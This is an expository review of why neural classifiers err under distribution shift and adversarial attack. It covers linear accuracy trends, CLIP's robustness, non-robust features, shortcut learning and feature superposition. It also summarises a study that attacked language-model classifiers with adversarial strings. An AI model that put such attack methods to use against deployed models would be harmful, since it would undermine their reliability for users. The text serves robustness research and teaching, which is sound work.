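In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on its training distribution against its accuracy on a shifted one. They transformed both accuracies with $\Phi^{-1}$, the function that converts error rates into distances in the half-space formula. On many shifts, the points fell on a nearly straight line.

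| Training data | Shifted test | Share of variation the line accounts for ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the collection | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite pictures | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |

Models trained on 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10 showed the same linear relationship between ordinary misclassifications and errors on shifted inputs as models trained on the full dataset. Adding images from the same source therefore reduces both kinds of error together. No other two kinds of error in this literature rise and fall together so regularly.

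Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which such a line appears. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds with standard deviation σ, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$. A linear classifier with a weight vector θ of length 1 is then right with probability $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. The shift changes the centre to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where Δ is a random direction, and the spread to $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these gives

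$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta .$$

In $d$ dimensions, $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, so the last term almost vanishes when $d$ is large, and all classifiers lie on one line. In a simulation with α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% accuracy on the original data has about 87.5% accuracy after the shift. Errors before and after the shift share a cause here, since both depend on how well θ lines up with the difference between the classes.

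An adversary who knows the classifiers can choose a Δ that points against some of them. In the simulation's 100,000 dimensions, the last term for a classifier that Δ opposes exactly is about 316 times its typical size for a random Δ. The term then differs between classifiers, so the linear relationship no longer holds.

### Why Gaussian noise leaves the line

The models' accuracy in fog follows the line closely, but the line accounts for only 44% of the variation in their accuracy under Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, so that it was strongest in the directions where the images vary most, the figure rose to 93%.

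Their Gaussian model suggests why. Let the matrix Σ describe how much the data vary in each direction, and let the noise have standard deviation $s$. A linear classifier's accuracy is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^{\top}\Sigma\,\theta}}\right)\ \text{on clean data and}\quad \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^{\top}\Sigma\,\theta+s^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2}}\right)\ \text{in noise.}$$

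Photographs vary greatly in a few directions and very little in most others. A classifier can put large weights on the low-variation directions with almost no loss of accuracy on clean data, but noise adds variation there, and the extra term $s^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ grows with those weights. Two classifiers with equal clean accuracy can therefore perform very differently in noise. The length of θ also determines how much an attacker can gain, as in the linear model of Moayeri and colleagues. In this model, errors in noise and errors on adversarial examples both depend on the length of θ, which clean accuracy barely constrains. This fits the link that Ford and colleagues found between the two kinds of error.

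Noise and fog also responded in opposite ways in the training experiments, so corrupted inputs seem to be a mixture of errors, with fog closer to ordinary mistakes and noise closer to adversarial examples. But Miller and colleagues found that, for every corruption, the relationship between accuracy on clean and corrupted images is closer to linear on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, so the contrast between fog and noise may be weaker for larger photographs.

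Under some natural shifts, too, accuracy on the original distribution does not reliably predict accuracy on the shifted one. Models that were 95% accurate on tissue slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95% on slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can even reverse the relation, so that models that do better on the original distribution do worse on the shifted one.

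### CLIP and broader training data

Training on more pictures from the same source moves a network along the line, but getting well above the line seems to require pictures from other sources. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced the best-known example, CLIP, which learned to match 400 million pictures with their captions. CLIP can classify a picture without training on the labelled dataset, by picking the best fit from a set of short descriptions, one for each label. On natural shifts, this method shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted pictures by up to 75%.

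CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in several ways. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet training pictures and trained one network on the pictures with captions, as CLIP was trained, and another on the same pictures with class labels. At a given ImageNet accuracy, the two networks were about equally robust to distribution shift, and both were far less robust than the original CLIP. Learning from language therefore did not produce CLIP's robustness.

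Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping broad data but removing most of the language. They trained a network on about 15 million varied pictures from Flickr without captions, then taught it the ImageNet classes using only pictures whose captions contained a class name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP network trained on the full captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's. Changing the label descriptions or the matching objective made little difference, so they conclude that the training distribution explains nearly all of the gain in robustness.

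These experiments are convincing evidence about language, but weaker evidence about which property of the broader data matters. The networks in the second experiment were also far less accurate than the original CLIP, and *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still calls the source of CLIP's robustness an open question. One possible explanation is that a sketch is not a shifted input for a network trained on many sketches. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), Wang, Jia and colleagues think that overlap between the web pictures and the test sets may also account for part of the gains.

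### The same networks under attack

Wang and colleagues tested CLIP networks and ordinary ImageNet networks of the same design under natural shifts and adversarial attacks. The table shows two designs, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, which processes a picture as a sequence of small patches. All the attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

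| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 59.9 | 84.2 | 66.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 62.7 | 52.6 | 74.1 | 62.5 |
| ObjectNet | 35.8 | 39.8 | 51.1 | 53.5 |
| Sketches | 22.2 | 35.5 | 38.1 | 48.5 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 35.1 | 60.5 | 50.9 | 77.8 |
| Repeated gradient attack | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Attack that sees only the outputs | 57.9 | 30.5 | 75.5 | 42.8 |
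| Attack prepared on another network | 56.2 | 54.3 | 80.2 | 64.6 |

With the ResNet-50 design, CLIP gained 25 points on renditions and 13 on sketches, but it had no resistance to the gradient attack. It also did much worse than the ordinary network against the weaker attack, which uses only the network's outputs. CLIP's lower clean accuracy explains only part of that difference. With ViT-B/16, accuracy fell by about 9 points for the ordinary network and 24 for CLIP. Wang and colleagues ran the attacks on only 1,000 of the pictures.

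CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell while its accuracy on renditions rose. This doesn't contradict the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, because ImageNet is not CLIP's training distribution. CLIP's ordinary misclassifications would be errors on new pictures from the web collection it was trained on, which these tests don't measure.

On synthetic shifts such as the ImageNet-C corruptions, CLIP was less accurate than the matching ImageNet networks, but about equal to them after adjusting for its lower accuracy on clean images. CLIP's broad training also created a weakness by teaching it to read. When Wang and colleagues wrote the name of a wrong class on each picture, CLIP's accuracy fell much further than that of ordinary networks. These pictures are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the writing is plainly visible.

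Attacks also succeeded in later measurements. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), a CLIP network with a newer convolutional design classified 71.8% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly and 0.0% under attack. Across 13 other datasets, its accuracy averaged 71.6% on clean pictures and 0.0% under attack.

The pattern extends to detecting inputs from new classes. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) reports that CLIP separated the classes of CIFAR-100 from those of CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.947. Changing each colour value by at most 1 step out of 255 reduced the AUROC to below 0.10. CLIP was the least robust of the methods compared. Web-scale training can make a network good at recognising unfamiliar classes while leaving that ability as vulnerable to attack as the labels it assigns.

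### Fixed test sets and fresh searches

These comparisons are uneven because every network is tested on the same natural pictures, while an attacker searches for new inputs against each network. ImageNet-A, a fixed set of photographs that one ResNet-50 had misclassified, shows how much this matters. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than that ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, but among more accurate networks, each additional percentage point of ImageNet accuracy came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Wang and colleagues found that an ordinary ViT-B/16 classified 50.6% of the photographs correctly, compared with 0.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

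Adversarial examples prepared on another network similarly become much less effective. The ordinary ViT-B/16 still classified 80.2% of them correctly, close to its clean accuracy. So particular errors of both kinds disappear when a better network replaces an old one, but an attacker's chance of finding new ones remains near 100%. A fairer comparison would be to search a very large collection of natural photographs for each new network's mistakes, and that search would presumably also keep succeeding.

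### Scaling adversarial training

Adversarial errors do fall with scale when the training includes them. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 pictures. With training pictures of ideal quality, their main formula for the loss under attack is

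$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training pictures, and $E$ the loss that no amount of either removes. The other constants come from fitting the formula to the results.

Guided by such fits, they trained a network on 500 million samples, about 10,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. It correctly classified 93.68% of clean pictures and 73.71% of attacked ones, the latter about 3 points above the previous record. Extrapolation suggests that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. This compute estimate is very rough because it is many orders of magnitude beyond anything they trained.

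The ceiling may come more from the test than from the networks. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that the best network got wrong, and the researchers judged that 727 no longer showed their original class clearly. Some of these looked like a different class even to people, so their correct label had changed and they are by definition not adversarial examples. Without the 727 pictures, the network's accuracy under attack is 79.5%, and the researchers estimate human accuracy at about 96%. Invalid pictures inflate the count of adversarial errors, just as wrong labels inflate the count of ordinary errors on ImageNet, but most of the gap between networks and people remains.

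### Larger language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran a similar study on text in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They trained language models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters to classify emails, film reviews and other texts, then added short adversarial strings that did not change the correct answer. To exclude ordinary mistakes, they counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the original text correctly.

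Without adversarial training, larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack almost always succeeded against the smallest model in the Pythia family, but succeeded less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When the task was to judge whether the first word of a text is longer than the second, the largest Pythia model made about a third as many ordinary mistakes as the smallest (4.0% versus 12.4%) but was no harder to attack. Scaling up a family of models trained on the same text can therefore reduce ordinary errors without reducing adversarial ones.

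Adversarial training worked at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds of training with 1,000 examples per round cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. At any given size, doubling the computation for both attack and defence raises the attack's success rate, so the attacker keeps an advantage. That advantage shrinks as models grow, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually need less computation than attack if this trend continues.

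Neither study has settled the matter. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) cites both studies and still describes adversarial examples as easy to generate reliably but poorly understood.

### Whether adversarial errors only need more data

All these errors could still share one cause, too little data, if adversarial errors need far more data to fix than the others. The CIFAR-10 results give this some support. Robustness rises slowly and predictably with the number of training images, and its estimated ceiling is close to human performance on the same images.

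But the training on those pictures included attacks. If the amount of data were what mattered, CLIP's 400 million ordinary pictures should have made it at least slightly more resistant. Accuracy under attack can stay at zero even when resistance improves a little, so the size of the smallest successful change is a better measure. The gradient attack needed a median change of about one step out of 255 per colour value for the ordinary ViT-B/16, and about a quarter of a step for the CLIP version. CLIP's lower clean accuracy may account for part of that difference, but there is no sign that CLIP is more resistant. The Squiggles network also remained easy to attack despite training on millions of noise-free curves.

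The Pythia language models are a harder case for this reply. They were trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), but training on a few thousand attacked examples then improved their robustness more than all that text had. In that experiment, reducing adversarial errors took different data than reducing ordinary ones, not more of it.

These errors can all still be called gaps in the training data, but they are different gaps, and filling one often leaves the others open. This is true even among adversarial inputs. When Howe and colleagues trained models against strings added at the end of a text, the larger models also resisted strings inserted shortly before the end, but no model of any size reliably resisted strings placed at the beginning.

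## Predictive patterns that people do not use

Training on more data from the same source does little to make a network resist attack, possibly because the network learns the weakness from the data. A pattern can predict the label "dog" throughout a dataset without being part of what makes an animal a dog. A network that relies on that pattern will do well on test pictures from the same source but fail when something removes or reverses it. An attacker, a noisy camera or a new background could each do that, so reliance on such patterns is a serious candidate for a shared cause.

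### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the idea precise for adversarial examples. They consider two classes with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if some correlation survives when an attacker picks the worst allowed change δ for every picture:

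$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but small adversarial changes to the input can make it unreliable. Ordinary training lowers the loss using any useful feature, without favoring robust ones.

Suppose a classifier can use two independent features, left unscaled. Feature A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Feature B averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so it separates the classes as well as A does. The most accurate classifier adds A to ten times B and is right 92% of the time, compared with 84% for A alone. But a change of length 0.2 can move a typical input to this classifier's boundary, compared with a length of 1 for a classifier that uses only A. Using B improves accuracy because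 B is informative, but it also makes the classifier vulnerable because a small change can reverse B.

In the same example, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 lowers the accurate classifier's accuracy to 73%, while the A-only classifier stays at 83%. If fog halves the difference between the classes in A and leaves B unchanged, the accurate classifier falls only to 86%, but the A-only one falls to 69%. Dropping B therefore improves accuracy under attacks and noise but reduces it in fog, which is roughly what adversarial training did to real networks. In this model, adversarial errors and errors in noise share a cause, and errors in fog have a different one.

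Ilyas and colleagues analyse the general case of two Gaussian classes and find that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the distances that matter for the data and those that limit the attacker. For a fixed total amount of variation, vulnerability is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction. They also expect added noise to disturb non-robust features most, which would explain why training with noise makes networks more resistant. Ford and colleagues linked adversarial errors to errors on noisy inputs but did not explain why networks are sensitive to noise, and non-robust features are a possible explanation.

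### Training sets that keep one sort of feature

Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter out non-robust features, because nobody can list a photograph's features and delete the non-robust ones directly. For each CIFAR-10 training picture $x$, they started from another training picture, chosen at random, and changed its pixels step by step until it produced almost the same activations as $x$ in the network's penultimate layer. They gave the result the label of $x$. The features that the robust network uses now match that label, while everything else comes from the random picture and should carry no information about the label. The method assumes that changing the pixels to match some features leaves the others unchanged.

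They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, without attacks. As a control, they built a second set of pictures with an ordinary network as the filter. All accuracies below were measured on the original, unfiltered test pictures.

| Training | Clean pictures (%) | Attacks up to length 0.25 (%) | Attacks up to length 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
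| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Ordinary, filtered by the robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Ordinary, filtered by the ordinary network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Changing only the data made a network with the usual design and training method fairly robust, so these methods don't produce vulnerable networks on every dataset. The new network is still much less robust than the one used to filter its data. That network was adversarially trained, so the experiment doesn't show how to get robustness without using attacks.

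In the better-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues did the opposite and tried to leave only non-robust features useful. They trained an ordinary network, chose a wrong target label for each training picture, and used PGD to find a change of length at most 0.5 that made the network output the target. They then labelled the altered picture with the target. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with slightly altered pictures of dogs labelled "horse", for example. A second network trained only on this set still classified many unaltered test pictures correctly.

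They chose the targets in two ways. With random targets, the new network scored 63.3% on the CIFAR-10 test set, where guessing gives 10%. With a fixed target for each class, the next class on the list, it scored 43.7%. The fixed version is the harder test because all its training pictures of dogs, for example, are labeled "frog", so a network that learned what dogs look like to a person would call the test dogs frogs. To classify them correctly, it must have learned from the perturbation, the only other thing connecting the pictures to their labels. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the scores were 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones.

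The changes that PGD makes therefore contain patterns that also predict the labels of ordinary photographs. This could explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, since networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same patterns. Consistent with this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target set and found that the architectures that learned more from it were fooled more often by examples made for another network.

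### Objections to the experiment

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper and its authors' replies. The overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), reports that two commenters who had been sceptical, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both reproduced the mislabelled-data result with their own code.

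Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objects to the random targets. A small change towards "cat" may also make a picture slightly more cat-like in robust ways, and because random labels start out uncorrelated with everything, a network can learn from even a faint change. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features of the altered pictures and got 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set. He compares this with 88%, which is the figure for the nine-class ImageNet; the right comparison is 63.3%. A nonlinear classifier might recover more. With fixed targets, the same method gave 6.81%, which is below chance, as one would expect if the robust features were associated with the wrong label. The 43.7% obtained with fixed targets is therefore safer to rely on.

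The definition of a useful non-robust feature is also too broad. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) mixes a useful robust feature with a useless non-robust one. The mixture correlates with the label and an attacker can reverse it, so it meets the definition, although its useful part is robust. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues concede in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that the definition allows such mixtures, but point out that the fixed-target experiment rules them out as an explanation. With such mixtures, PGD would reverse only the useless part, and the new network would learn the useful part with the wrong label and fail. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the definition expresses, and a sharper definition was still missing.

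Another comment tests whether the perturbations matter. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, stopped training a CIFAR-10 network after two passes through the data, when it scored 63.1% on test pictures. He had it label the 50,000 training pictures and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, unaltered. A new network trained only on these pictures and their wrong labels reached 49.7% on the test set. He also had a handwritten-digit network label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained on these pictures and labels classified 91% of real digits correctly.

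A network can thus learn from ordinary mistakes, and from labels given to inputs from new classes, much as it does from adversarial examples. Wallace explains all three results as distillation, in which one network learns what another has learned by training on its outputs. Engstrom and colleagues answer that this restates their own hypothesis. If a half-trained network labels a horse on grass as a frog because frogs often appear on green, a network trained on that wrong label still learns that green goes with frogs, which helps on the test set. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) instead attribute the mislabelled-data result to interference between useful features.

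Wallace's result suggests a common cause, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In all three cases, the network applies patterns that usually work to a picture where they give the wrong answer. The same patterns also produce its correct answers, so they don't explain why the network gets these particular pictures wrong, or why an invisible change can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

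Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for adversarial examples without useful features and found plenty. His search attacks one network, $f$, while ten other networks $f_i$, trained on the same data from different random starting points, hold it back. Instead of only lowering the loss of $f$ on the target label $t$, it lowers the sum

$$L(f,x,t)+\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y),$$

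where $y$ is the correct label. If a change makes the picture look like the target class to networks in general, the second term rises, and the search avoids it. What remains is a change that works on $f$ alone.

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with these examples. The last two columns give the accuracy of a new network trained on them, scored once against the correct labels and once with every label moved to the next class, as in its training data.

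| Attack | Fools $f$ (%) | Fools a new network (%) | Correct labels (%) | Moved labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit per colour value | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's search, same limit | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, limit on length | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's search, same limit | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

His examples fooled the attacked network almost every time and almost never fooled a new one. A network trained on them learned the moved labels, as a person would have, and got nearly all the real labels wrong. His limit on the length of a perturbation was 2.5, five times that of Ilyas and colleagues, so the figures are not directly comparable.

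The test may understate how much evidence for the target class these examples contain. The second term also strengthens the features that the ten networks use to identify the original class, and a new network may learn those features instead of the weak evidence for the target. Random targets would make the test fairer, because the original class would then not predict the label. Still, the examples fail to fool new networks, which shows that whatever changes the output of $f$ is mostly specific to $f$.

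The data in Nakkiran's second example contain no fragile pattern. The pictures are either all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such pictures until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to reverse its answer on almost every test picture. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The vulnerability here comes from memorising wrong labels. The Squiggles network was vulnerable without any wrong labels to memorise, so adversarial examples have at least two sufficient causes.

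Engstrom and colleagues accept this. They say they meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing the defects of networks won't remove those. Nakkiran's examples don't transfer to other networks, and networks trained on them don't learn to classify normal images, which they say fits the link they had proposed between transfer and learning. They also claim that networks trained on their fixed-target set pick up the non-robust patterns more readily than the robust ones. In Nakkiran's replication with PGD, that was true for the limit on length (33.2% against 27.3%) but not for the limit per colour value (23.7% against 40.4%), so the preference seems to depend on the attack.

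Two searches on one network, with the same pictures, targets and limits, found adversarial examples with different explanations. An adversarial example is the result of a search, and the search exploits whatever weakness it reaches first. If adversarial examples don't all share a cause, a theory that gives them the same cause as other kinds of error can be true of only some of them.

### From small changes to other shifts

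In another comment that Engstrom and colleagues summarise, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued that the hypothesis was too narrow. Researchers studying distribution shift had long held that networks rely on superficial correlations and fail when these change. Gilmer and Hendrycks saw non-robust features as a special case of this, and an adversarial example as a distribution shift chosen to be as bad as possible. They wanted researchers to study many kinds of change, not just tiny perturbations, and pointed out that adversarial training reduces some errors but increases errors on foggy images.

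In reply, Engstrom and colleagues agreed that robustness should cover more than small perturbations and that sensitivity to noise can be a sign of useful non-robust features. But they noted that researchers had mostly regarded this sensitivity as a defect that better networks would not have.

Gilmer and Hendrycks's principle is compatible with many separate causes. Fine texture, a grassy background and the colour of a hospital's slides are all superficial correlations, but a network can stop using one and keep using the others. The mixed effects of adversarial training fit separate causes better than a single mechanism.

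Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the term "robust features" to corruptions, but with a different meaning. They call a feature robust if corrupting the picture changes the feature's value inside the network only a little, relative to the change in the picture. This definition ignores the label, so a feature that never responds to anything would count as robust, and an unstable feature need not predict anything. They found that networks lose less accuracy with the more stable half of their features, which shows that stability matters but not that fog causes errors through useful patterns that people overlook. Showing that would take something like the mislabelled-data experiment, with a new network learning to classify clean photographs from the effects of corruption alone. It is hard to see how to design one, because fog isn't designed to push a picture toward a chosen class.

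Two other works question whether the features are real. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether they are aspects of the world that people fail to notice or artefacts of how networks process pictures. It also describes a study in which people guessed the labels that machines gave to adversarial images. For two methods of generating the images, their guesses matched the machine's labels well above chance, so people can perceive at least some of these patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines the features across different learning paradigms. This is a sensible challenge because accuracy on CIFAR-10 shows only that a pattern helps to sort those ten classes in that dataset. A camera setting that happened to go with pictures of ships would also help to sort them.

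### Shortcut learning as a cause of everything

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues make the widest claim of this type in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They argue that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning. Of the decision rules that fit the training data, only some also work on new data from the same distribution. Only a few of those keep working when the distribution changes, including the intended rule. A shortcut is a rule that works on new data from the same distribution but fails when the distribution changes.

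The smallest example in "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions and did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the positions no longer matched the shapes, it did no better than guessing. Shape and position predicted the label equally well in training, so the training pictures did not show that shape was the intended rule.

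Out-of-distribution inputs fit this account best. Networks fail to recognise cows on a beach because the cows in the training data stood on grass. A network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans did badly on scans from new hospitals because it had learned to identify the hospital and use how common pneumonia was there. It identified the hospital partly from a metal token visible on the scan. Corrupted inputs fit the account only partly. Noise and blur damage fine texture, which a network may rely on. But heavy fog hides parts of the object, so even a network that used only the intended features would lose evidence.

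Geirhos and colleagues attribute adversarial examples "at least partly" to shortcuts, citing Ilyas and colleagues. Shortcuts do not explain Nakkiran's examples. The pattern that fools only one network is not a rule that does well on ordinary test data. The black and white squares contain no shortcut, since the network starts to fail on them when it memorises wrong labels.

Shortcuts explain misclassified test pictures poorly, because a shortcut is by definition a rule that works on data from the training distribution. Geirhos and colleagues class rules that fail there as overfitting. Shortcuts still fail on exceptions within an ordinary test set, as when ViT-3B labelled dishes a dishwasher. But the reviewers of that network's mistakes attributed far more of them to confusion between similar classes than to such spurious cues. Apparent mistakes caused by wrong test labels have nothing to do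 with shortcuts.

Inputs from new classes are harder to explain by shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues show an abstract pattern of curves and lines that standard networks label "guitar" with high certainty. A person sees no guitar, but the pattern shares some feature with a guitar's body or strings that was enough to identify guitars in training. Shortcuts may explain which label a network gives an unfamiliar input and why it is so confident, but not why it gives a label at all. Even a network that had learned exactly the intended rule would have to choose a label for an otter if it had no otter class. Geirhos and colleagues exclude white noise as a test of generalisation because it has no intended answer.

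The theory also risks being true by definition. Any rule that does well on ordinary data and badly on changed data counts as a shortcut, whatever the reason, and which rule is "intended" depends on what people had in mind. To explain an error, somebody has to name the shortcut and show that removing it removes the error. This is possible for the stars and moons and for backgrounds, but nobody has done it for most errors on photographs.

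### Errors from ignoring a change

The errors so far come from a network reacting to something it should have ignored, but a network can also err by ignoring something it should have reacted to. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) distinguish these two types of error in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They found that on MNIST and ImageNet they could replace the class-specific content of almost any picture without changing the network's hidden activations. A person would label the new picture differently, but the network keeps the old label. The usual definition of an adversarial example doesn't cover this case, because the correct label has changed. If the activations really are the same, a detector that reads only those activations can't detect the error either.

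Jacobsen and colleagues trace the failure partly to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Once a few features push that probability close to one, the loss is close to zero, and further training does little to make the network learn anything else about the class. The same reasoning appears in the account of shortcuts, and it suggests how both types of error could arise together. For example, a network that identifies cows by grass responds too much to changes in the grass and too little to changes in the cow.

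Making a network less sensitive to small perturbations can make it more likely to miss changes that alter the true class. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to withstand perturbations up to a fixed size are easier to fool with such changes than undefended classifiers, even when the changes stay within the size limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and a change of length 0.8 can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8. The training objective rewards the answer "3" everywhere within distance 1, including at the 8. To meet it, the network has to ignore the strokes that distinguish the two digits. A smaller limit would avoid this for that picture, but the distance to another class differs from picture to picture, so no single limit works for all of them.

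The thresholding MNIST network shows how this could happen. The threshold that protects it from small changes would also hide a stroke drawn in dark grey. The same difficulty arises with photographs. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, some attacked CIFAR-10 pictures no longer clearly showed their original class. A network that kept the original label on those pictures would have scored higher but made more real mistakes.

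Excessive sensitivity therefore can't explain all these errors, because correcting it makes some of them more common. Reliance on the wrong features can explain both types, but a full explanation must also specify which features matter for which pictures. The answers found so far vary among grass, fine texture, memorised labels and the missing stroke of an 8.

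## Interference between features inside the network

A network can err because it relies on the wrong patterns, such as grass or fine texture. It may also err because of how it stores patterns. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, and researchers commonly assume that a feature such as "has fur" corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has to distinguish the 1,000 ImageNet classes using 512 activations. A network can get around this limit through superposition, which means storing more features than the space has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles.

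### What a readout picks up

Suppose an input activates feature $i$ by an amount $a_i$, and $v_i$ is that feature's direction, with length 1. The activations are then the sum $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$. To read off feature $j$, the next layer projects $h$ onto $v_j$:

$$v_j\cdot h \;=\; a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with $v_j$. Most features are inactive on ordinary inputs, so the sum has few terms and stays small. The network can then remove it by setting any readout below a threshold to zero.

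An attacker can defeat the threshold by making many small contributions add up. In an example constructed for this report, 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, and a perturbation activates each of them by 0.1, so each adds 0.005 to the target's readout. If all the contributions have the same sign, they add up to 0.5. If the signs are random, most of them cancel, and the sum is typically about $0.005\times\sqrt{100}=0.05$. With a threshold of 0.2, the aligned perturbation always reaches the threshold, while a random one does so about once in 25,000 tries.

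An attacker can align the signs by following the gradient, but random noise can't. Noise errors still depend on interference, because doubling every overlap doubles both the 0.5 and the 0.05. On this account, more superposition should mean more errors of both kinds, but noise should have to be much stronger than an attack to cause them, as is the case in practice. Fog and blur are harder to place because they change many features together, but in a pattern that nobody has chosen to match the overlaps.

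How much an attacker gains from interference also depends on how the size of the change is limited. If each feature may change by up to 0.1, changing the target feature adds 0.1 to its readout, and changing the other hundred adds 0.5 in total. If instead the total length of the change may be up to 1, changing only the target adds 1, and the best mixture of changes adds 1.12. But interference raises the readout without adding real evidence for the target feature, whereas raising the feature directly does add evidence and so may change the correct label.

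### Toy models with known features

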